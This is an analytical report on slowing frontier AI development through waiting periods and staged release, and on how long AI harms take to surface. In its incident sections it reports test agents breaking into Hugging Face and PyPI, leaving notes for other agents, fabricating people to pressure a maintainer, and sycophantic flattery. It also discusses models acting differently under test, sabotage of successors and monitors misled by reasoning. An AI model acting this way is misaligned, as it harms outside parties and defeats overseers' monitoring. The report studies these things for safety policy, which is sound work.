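A short calculation shows how these waits add up. Suppose that researchers work at speed s₁ with the old model and s₂ with the new one. In a wait of L days, they do work that would have taken L × s₁/s₂ days with the new model, so the wait costs them

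L × (1 − s₁/s₂)

days. Suppose that AI makes research ten times faster over six generations of models, each of which raises the speed by 47%. A 14-day wait then costs 4.5 days per generation, or 27 days in all. A 60-day wait costs 19 days per generation, or 115 in all. If progress comes in many small improvements instead, the total approaches L × ln 10, which is 32 days for the shorter wait and 138 for the longer one.

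Gould and Bostock's figures are close to these, although their model is far more detailed. The approximation works only for waits that are short compared with the time research takes to speed up, so it is of little use for a nine-month rule. But it shows why the total delay is about twice the wait, and why a 60-day rule cannot cause a two-year delay unless AI speeds up research enormously.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates, which use two other milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work. The estimates for the 60-to-90-day rule assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

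For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of capping companies' capabilities research at 15% of their compute, also from January 2027.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | SAR | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | TED-AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
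| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | SAR | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Six-week postponement of main training | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The delays grow from SAR to superintelligence because each speed-up in research means that waiting loses more progress. The six-week postponement has so little effect because other research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

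All of these numbers come from one group's modelling, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland's numbers are medians of wide distributions. In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) adapted the same model and varied how fast AI learns to judge whether experimental results will hold up in real use. TED-AI arrives in February 2029 with slow learning and in June 2027 with fast learning. That 20-month difference is four times the largest delay Lifland gives for a waiting period. The delay itself may be less uncertain than the date, because in the approximation above it depends on how much AI speeds up research in total, not on when the speed-up happens.

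A rule's start date still matters, because the rule can't affect progress made before then. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A law that took a year to pass could come too late to delay SAR.

### Objections

Critics who fear an AI catastrophe mostly object that the periods are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models come between the start of recursive self-improvement and the loss of human control. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Häggström calls this optimistic, and it is, because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. If research continued during the waits and became ten times faster over the six generations, the calculation above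 would give 27 days.

Lifland welcomes the 60-to-90-day rule as a first step but wants a longer wait, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei's proposal would allow an agency to extend the period. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day trial as practice, because a company that has never held back a model from its own researchers has to work out how to do it. But the wait could increase beyond 14 days and still serve as practice, and Amodei has given no schedule for increasing it.

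A company might also evade a waiting period by introducing a series of models that are each only slightly better, since Amodei's rule covers models with "significantly greater capabilities". Wang would compare every checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so small gains would add up until the rule applied. A developer who wrongly declared a model exempt would face a penalty.

Deciding which work counts is harder. A new model might repair a data pipeline for the security team, and the capabilities team might then use the same pipeline. Amodei notes that AI companies have for years used their models for routine tasks such as writing code to filter training data. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that another of their proposals would require auditors to identify which interactions with AI amount to automating research.

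Wang avoids most of this problem by barring all internal use except safety testing, but that rule can also block useful work. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems during its six-week postponement, and Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models did much of the searching. Under Wang's rule, a new model could not have helped until its waiting period ended, unless an auditor made an exception.

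Brinton suggests a simpler rule that lets companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Anyone could check whether a model had been released. But the rule sets no minimum time, and a company that wanted to use a stronger model as a research assistant would have a reason to release it sooner.

The objection that matters most to the companies is that waiting helps rivals. Anthropic's current policy includes a general version of this objection, that if careful developers stop and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Lifland estimates that a company that adopted the 60-to-90-day wait alone would reach TED-AI 3.5 to 5 months later, which could erase its lead over its US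 competitors. The 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. The Straits Times attributes the difference between the two waiting periods to competition and pressure from investors.

A law that bound every US company would remove the first of these worries but not the one about China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the main US advantage is its AI compute, about nine times as much as China's, not a research lead of a few months. More compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so the advantage should grow in value as AI takes over more of the work. Parrack recognises that this depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips from China.

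Slower US progress may also slow China because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, Chinese companies would have weaker US models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the US has a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Häggström argues that what competitors do should not matter, because someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days alone but not 60, which suggests that it has limited how much of its lead it will give up.

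### Slowing progress and observing effects

A waiting period between AI models can slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next, or give people time to find out what a model does. The wait slows research even if nobody examines the model. Whether people learn anything depends on what the model does during the wait and how long its harms take to appear.

Amodei's waiting period is mainly meant to slow development, and the proposal calls it a speed limit. It can be any length that produces the desired delay, though the modelling suggests that even a 90-day wait would produce only a few months of delay. Wang's waiting period is meant for observing the model, so Wang expects to lengthen it as models develop problems that short tests are worse at finding. Its length needs to be based on how long problems take to appear, as in a drug trial.

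A 14-day waiting period contains ten business days, half the time that is appropriate for most evaluation methods under the EU code. That is enough for automated tests and a first round of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, but not for work like METR's three weeks on GPT-5. One tester said that some of GPT-4's abilities had taken two months to find. Testers would have missed those abilities in 14 days and found them in 90, and 60 days would have been borderline.

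Testers can partly make up for a short window by running many copies of a model at once. A thousand copies running for 14 days provide 336,000 hours of operation, in which a fault that occurs on average once in 10,000 hours would turn up about 34 times. But a fault that appears only after one copy has accumulated 30 days of memories would not turn up, however many copies the testers ran. The problems that Wang expects to be hardest to find quickly are of this kind, including behaviour over long tasks, the effects of memory, and the interactions of large groups of agents. A 60-day or 90-day wait would give testers time to watch a model finish a month-long task and possibly repeat it.

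Some models may also behave differently when they detect a test, a possibility raised in Anthropic's policy. If a fault never appears under test conditions, F(w) in the formula for a clean result is zero for every window, so 90 uneventful days provide no more evidence about the fault than 14.

A waiting period cannot reveal harms that come from the use it forbids. Suppose a model would plant a hidden flaw in its successor if it worked on the successor's training. It does no such work during the wait, so there is no flaw to find, just as the Comet airliners built up no metal fatigue while they were grounded. The model can plant the flaw only once the wait ends, and the harm might not show until months later, when the successor is trained and in use. Testers can set up imitation research tasks during the wait and watch for sabotage, but this depends on the model treating the tasks as real.

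Limited use would provide more direct evidence than a ban followed by full access. After the initial tests, a company could let the new model assist one small team on a project that does not feed into the next frontier model, and have people check all its work before other teams use it. This would resemble sentinel dosing. Its value would depend on someone finding a flaw in that work before the rest of the company started to rely on the model.

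## Staged release of AI models to wider groups of users

A staged release restricts who outside the company can use a model, whereas a waiting period restricts what the company itself may do with it. Developers have staged either the size of the model or the number of users. In 2019 OpenAI released successively larger versions of its GPT-2 model to everyone, which is like raising the dose in a drug trial. In 2026 Anthropic gave a single model to successively larger groups, which is like treating more people at the same dose.

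### GPT-2

GPT-2 is a language model that continues text a user gives it. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing out of 10, and OpenAI published scores for the three larger sizes.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Step ratio | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
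| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 2.0 | 6.91 |

OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that spreading the release over nine months gave OpenAI time to study each size before releasing the next, and gave the public time to become warier of what it read.

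Between stages, OpenAI watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It also gave four research groups early access to the full-size model. The groups studied how readers responded to its text, how extremists might use the model, what biases it had, and whether software could detect text it had written.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a practical system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If 1% of articles are machine-written and a detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine text, only 16% of the articles it flags will be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the share is 91%.

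OpenAI found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone had written code to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues say this discussion had declined by mid-May, and attribute it to press coverage of the first release. They acknowledge that their monitoring could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, so the evidence mostly concerned amateurs.

OpenAI cited the small rise in credibility from the third model size to the fourth as a reason for the final release. In August it had said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the third size, could change its plans. These conditions were looser than a drug trial's stopping rule because OpenAI did not specify how much harm would be too much.

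Other people could also build the model themselves. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI went ahead with the last stage partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

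Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger and making its work hard to check. Press coverage included headlines such as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral board choose the early users.

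### Releases that nobody can reverse

OpenAI could not reverse any stage of the GPT-2 release because it published the model's weights, the file of parameters that anyone can copy and run. A developer that instead hosts a model on its own computers and lets people use it over the internet can monitor use and withdraw access, but only while the weights stay private.

In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reports that the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Solaiman considers it unreliable to limit who may download a model, because researchers share files with one another.

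Some developers now plan short gaps between release stages. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the Chinese company Moonshot opened hosted access to its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. The weights of the largest GPT-2 model came out 264 days after GPT-2 was announced. Publishing weights doesn't immediately let everyone run a model, though. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3.

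Researchers running a drug trial can stop giving the drug to new patients after a bad result. A developer that has published a model's weights can stop offering the file, but it cannot remove existing copies or stop people from sharing them.

### Limited releases in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had no plans to make it generally available. The company's Project Glasswing programme gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a model as good.

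Eight weeks later, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and fixing them had become the bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many in industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. Anthropic said the work was urgent because other companies would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

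In the same post, on 2 June, Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic managed this by having an older model, Opus 4.8, answer when a user asks about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had gone from a handful of users to a public version in under three months.

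But the public version lacked the abilities that had worried Anthropic most. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that in November the company still limited its Mythos models to vetted organisations and, by default, kept those organisations' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The US government had meanwhile ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later allowed it to restore access. Anthropic could suspend access because it hosts both models.

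OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a much shorter first stage. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked for the limited release on security grounds, the first such government request before a launch. On 26 June OpenAI gave access to a "small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government. It launched the model publicly on 9 July. According to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, the Commerce Department approved the launch after further government testing.

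| Model | First stage | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Smallest version, for anyone | About 3 months | OpenAI's planned release of a larger version |
| Stable Diffusion | Hosted access | 12 days | A leak |
| Mythos Preview | Roughly 50 organisations | 8 weeks | Anthropic's decision to protect more industries |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | 13 days | Government approval |
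| Kimi K3 | Hosted access | 11 days | Moonshot's publication of the weights |

OpenAI objected to making government-approved access permanent, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

### What a small first group can't show

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 ways to reduce risk. One was to start with few users and applications and add more as monitoring built confidence. Several experts thought this would reveal unexpected problems early and give developers time to respond. But Uuk and colleagues did not include it among their eight priority measures, and the experts raised several doubts about it.

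Some harms may appear only when a model has more users, or more varied ones. If one user in 10,000 would seriously misuse a model, a random group of 200 would have a 98% chance of including none of them, while a million users would include about 100. Other harms don't exist on a small scale. A million people acting on the same flawed advice, for example, could disrupt a market in a way that 200 people could not.

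People planning misuse can also wait for the full release, so earlier stages may not show what they would do with the model. Vetting the first users makes the first stage safer but less informative about misuse. Banks and software companies that use a model to repair their own systems provide little evidence of what a criminal would do with it. Similarly, a drug trial that enrols only healthy volunteers will miss a harm that occurs only in people with liver disease.

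Experts in the survey also noted that staged access does little if the developer will eventually publish the weights, and that a first stage in which no problems appear can create false assurance. They were told to assume a legal requirement, good execution and a competent regulator, so voluntary staging by a company eager to sell its model would probably do worse.

Project Glasswing partly avoids these objections because its main purpose is to let defenders prepare. Repairing a flaw protects people even if the first group reveals nothing about how the public will use the model. The stage therefore needs to last as long as the repairs take.

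### How long defenders need

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from the defender's patch. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success that depends on which AI model that side has.

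If the weekly chance of completing a step is k, the step takes 1/k weeks on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving out the attacker's option of working from the patch, gives these times:

| Who has which model | Attacker is ready | Defender ships the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6, the older model | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
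| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the better model to both sides increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead.

The developer then chooses the early-access window that maximises the defender's benefit minus a fixed penalty for each week of delay. For Mythos Preview, the best window was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and 12 weeks with one. In simulations that varied the weekly chances within their estimated uncertainty, some early access for defenders was best 80% to 95% of the time for each new model.

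The length of the head start is much less certain than the case for having one. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on the cost of delay, so they chose a value. They got the weekly chances from an AI model playing five kinds of security expert. The result also depends on attackers staying a full generation behind until the window closes. If attackers steal the model or get an equivalent elsewhere, the defender loses the advantage but the developer still bears the cost of delay.

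Commey allows for this. In Commey's model, attackers obtain a good enough substitute at a rate λ per year, and the selected defenders put their protection in place at a rate μ. With a window of τ years, the chance that the defenders finish before the attackers have a substitute and before public release is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table uses Commey's baseline values (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) and a less favourable example from the same paper (μ = 0.5, λ = 4).

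| Window | Baseline | Slow defenders, fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 8% | 2% |
| 63 days | 32% | 6% |
| 168 days | 58% | 10% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |

In the last column, the chance never exceeds 11%, however long the window, because attackers usually find a substitute before the defenders finish. Helping defenders work faster would do more good there than extending the window.

Commey also considers defenders left out of the early group, such as small hospitals and volunteer programmers. If attackers find substitutes faster than these defenders do, restriction delays the defenders more. This alone doesn't justify publishing the weights, since publication also gives the model to casual criminals who would never have found a substitute. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44%, a defender-first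 window in 31%, permanent restriction in 18% and publication with few safeguards in 7%. These shares shifted considerably when Commey widened or narrowed the assumed ranges, and no data supports any particular set of ranges.

The formula assumes that attackers are as likely to get a substitute in the first week as in any later one. In practice, substitutes may arrive more predictably. Commey cites UK government tests from July 2026 in which the best models with published weights matched the cybersecurity performance of private models released four to seven months earlier. If attackers depended on such models, a two-month window would be fairly safe, but a 168-day window (about five and a half months) might not be.

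### How fast everyone should adopt

Economists have asked the broader question of how quickly a whole economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In 2023 Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman published a model in which a new technology raises productivity but may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot go back to the old technology. The main variables are how likely the new technology is to be dangerous, how fast it improves, and how much damage it would do.

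"Regulating Transformative Technologies" (Acemoglu and Lensman) finds that adoption should start slowly and speed up as time passes without a disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that the danger would take five years on average to appear. After five years with no sign of danger, the chance is down to 8%, and after ten it is 3%. The paper also finds that faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

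This result depends on people learning about the danger over time, however little they use the technology. Joshua Gans argued in 2024 that they may learn mainly from using it. In that case, slow adoption also slows learning, which is generally a reason to adopt faster, especially if people can reverse course.

The two assumptions suit different kinds of harm. Suppose each person's use has the same small chance each year of revealing a rare harm. With a tenth as many users, discovery takes ten times as long on average, so total use before discovery is the same. But if a harm always takes years to appear, as with some gene therapies, having fewer users each year exposes fewer people before the first case. Staged release therefore protects more against slow harms than against rare ones, provided each stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear.

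## The lag between an AI model's release and visible harm

Harm from AI has taken anywhere from two days to more than three years to become public. This lag has four parts:

total lag = onset + detection + attribution + disclosure

Onset is the time from the model's release to the first harm. Detection is the time from that harm until someone who could act on it notices a problem. Attribution is the time from then until they connect the problem with a particular model, and disclosure is the time from attribution until the public knows. Drug trial staff can usually detect and attribute harm quickly because they know who took the drug and when. With AI, either detection or attribution can take longer than onset.

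### A flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they wrote, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the problem on 27 April. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the previous version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

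All four parts of the lag fitted into about two days because the harm was visible in the replies, a very large number of people were comparing them, and the model had changed on a known date. Willison (2025) notes that GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch in May 2024, or about one every ten weeks, so OpenAI had plenty of time to respond before the next one.

Two days was still long enough to expose a great many people, as OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, a short news summary, reports that expert testers had found the model "slightly off" before release. OpenAI gave more weight to good results from its automated tests and a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. People often like flattery, so a longer A/B test based on what users liked might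 only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

OpenAI replaced the flattering update to GPT-4o with an earlier version of the model. In a case involving the model in use before that update, the alleged harm took much longer to come to light. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork that September. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. His parents found his conversations after his death and sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. OpenAI denied in court that it had caused his death.

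He died 333 days after GPT-4o's release, and the lawsuit followed 137 days later, 470 days after the release. In an earlier case, the lawsuit came about 25 months after launch. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations on the service, and his mother sued in October 2024. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

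The date of a lawsuit shows when a family went public, which may be long after the first harm of that kind. Company data could reveal more, but OpenAI published none on this until 27 October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch. It estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The figures are based on what users write and do not show how ChatGPT affects them, since people already in crisis may turn to it for help.

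A small effect on suicides, in either direction, would be very hard to find in death statistics. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among 800 million people even if none of them had ever used a chatbot. If chatbots raised the risk by 1%, they would cause 720 more deaths a year, or about two a day worldwide, and no coroner would see anything unusual.

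### Loss of skill

Using AI for a task may also make people worse at doing it unaided. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced a tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors used it for only some patients, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after.

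Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational, so lost skill is only one possible cause. The clinics did 74% more examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, and the doctors may have been more rushed. With the tool switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original unaided rate. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

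No doctor could have noticed the change from their own results. The doctors did an average of 42 unaided examinations each before and 34 after. With so few examinations, chance typically moves the difference between the two rates by about 10 percentage points. A clinic that used the tool for every patient would have had no unaided examinations to compare, and might have learned of the loss only when the tool failed.

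If the effect is real, it appeared within three months. The examinations ended in March 2022, and the study came out 41 months later, in August 2025. Almost all of the lag was the time people took to look at records that already existed.

### Break-ins during tests

In 2026, several AI models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Some of these models had not yet been released and one was never meant for release, so it is more useful to measure the lag from the break-in than from the release date.

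In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when they began looking for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July and, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), ran their own code on 41 of its servers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. One of OpenAI's teams saw such notes, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. But the leaders who dealt with an outage of the store in early July did not know about the notes or understand their importance. OpenAI finished rebuilding the store on 8 July and restarted its tests, and the agents were back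 on the internet the same day.

OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected the activity with Hugging Face a day later. Hugging Face had already found the intruder and announced on 16 July that it was an AI agent, so the public heard of the harm before anyone had attributed it to a particular model. Tom's Hardware counts ten days from the main break-in to OpenAI's admission on 21 July. Detection took 68 days, measured from the first note in May.

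The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, caught a similar problem sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models had open access to the internet. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code for a real software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

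This activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security staff got an alert about data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and they stopped every run within about an hour. The detection was partly luck, because the alert came from general security monitoring and an agent that avoided Tor might have carried on for longer. AISI published its account on 4 August.

Anthropic started looking for incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package within about an hour but could not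 identify an AI model as its source. The incidents affected three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

The search had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. It disclosed the January incident on 9 September, between 221 and 251 days after it happened.

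In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Evidence of the January break-in was already in Anthropic's logs. The break-in happened during tests of an early version, and METR was describing public use, so its statement was accurate as far as anyone knew. But an absence of known incidents is weak evidence of safety unless someone has searched for them.

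Working out why a model caused harm can take much longer than working out which model did it. On 30 July Anthropic thought its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because it had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. By 9 September it instead blamed reckless behaviour and biased reasoning. When Anthropic showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the PyPI incident separately, the model judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning only about 1% of the time.

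Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the PyPI incident because the reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found similar invalid justifications in models from other companies. AISI (2026) published this work on causes on 23 October, 90 days after the activity began.

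### Reporting delays in incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents are of limited use for measuring these lags because they mostly record when a report appeared. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that the report can come days to months after the event, and proposes a correction that epidemiologists use for late case reports. If a share G(d) of incidents normally becomes public within d days, dividing the number known so far by G(d) gives an estimate of the true number. For example, if 30 incidents from the past month are known and 20% usually become public within a month, the estimate is 150. The estimate would double to 300 if the share were actually 10%.

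The correction requires accurate delays from past incidents, which the records often lack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) covers the malicious PyPI package. Anthropic had not said when the event took place, so the editor entered the disclosure date, 30 July, as the incident date. A delay from incident to disclosure calculated from that entry would be zero.

Reports also reach the databases haphazardly. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that most contributors to the AI Incident Database read about an incident in the news and submit it. Reporting is voluntary, and contributors have no incentive to do it, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Submissions can then wait for review. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) found that editors had not yet dealt with a class's reports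 nearly two weeks after the class sent them in. Even after publication, the cause and extent of the harm often remain uncertain, which *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) considers unavoidable.

Harms that only the developer can see depend on the developer's own timetable. Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage in mid-September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The public learned of it about two months later, when Smith (2025) and other journalists covered the announcement. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the oldest may have waited about nine months. (Anthropic says that it shared intelligence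 with authorities and other companies where appropriate.)

Legal reporting requirements may shorten this part of the lag. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for harm to report serious incidents. But those reports go to regulators and need not become public.

### How many successors come first

Dividing the lag by the interval between releases gives the number of newer models that a company will have released before the public learns of the harm:

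successors = total lag / release interval

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, and AISI published its pre-release tests of the next major model, GPT-6 Astra, 81 days later. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and version 5.2 in November, with 5.1 in between, so each step took about 11 weeks. An interval of 80 days between models is therefore a fair estimate for one company's main line in 2026.

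The last column below applies that interval to every case, including older ones, to show what the same lag would mean at the 2026 pace. Where the records do not separate detection, attribution and disclosure, the detection column gives their combined time.

| Case | Onset after release | Detection | Attribution | Disclosure | Total | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Under 2 days | 2 days or less | Almost none | Almost none | 2 days | 0 |
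| AISI's tests | In testing | 3 days | Hours | 7 days | 10 days | 0.1 |
| Hugging Face break-in | In testing | 9 days | 1 day | 1 day | 11 days | 0.1 |
| Espionage with Claude | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About 2 months | Over 2 months | Over 0.7 |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three incidents | In testing | 85–114 days | None | 6 days | 91–120 days | 1.1–1.5 |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | In testing | 6–8 months | None | 9–39 days | 221–251 days | 2.8–3.1 |
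| Raine's death (alleged link) | 333 days | 137 days (sum) | – | – | 470 days | 5.9 |
| Setzer's death (alleged link) | 17 months | 8 months (sum) | – | – | 25 months | 9.5 |
| Doctors' loss of skill (cause uncertain) | Under 3 months | 41 months (sum) | – | – | About 44 months | 17 |

The true number can be higher because companies have several lines of models. By the time Anthropic disclosed the incident with the early version of Opus 4.6, it had released at least six newer models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It released some of these only to selected organisations.

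A ratio well above 1 means that the next step comes before the harm from the last one is visible, as in a drug trial that raises the dose every two days when the harm takes seven days to appear. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows about 17-fold in 470 days, the lag in the Raine case. A harm in GPT-5.6 with the same lag would become public in October 2027. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would outlast only the shortest lags in the table.

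The cases also probably understate how long AI harms take to surface. A model released in 2026 cannot yet have a recorded lag of two years, so the rows for recent models include only harms that surfaced quickly. The rows with long lags are all for products released in 2024 or earlier.

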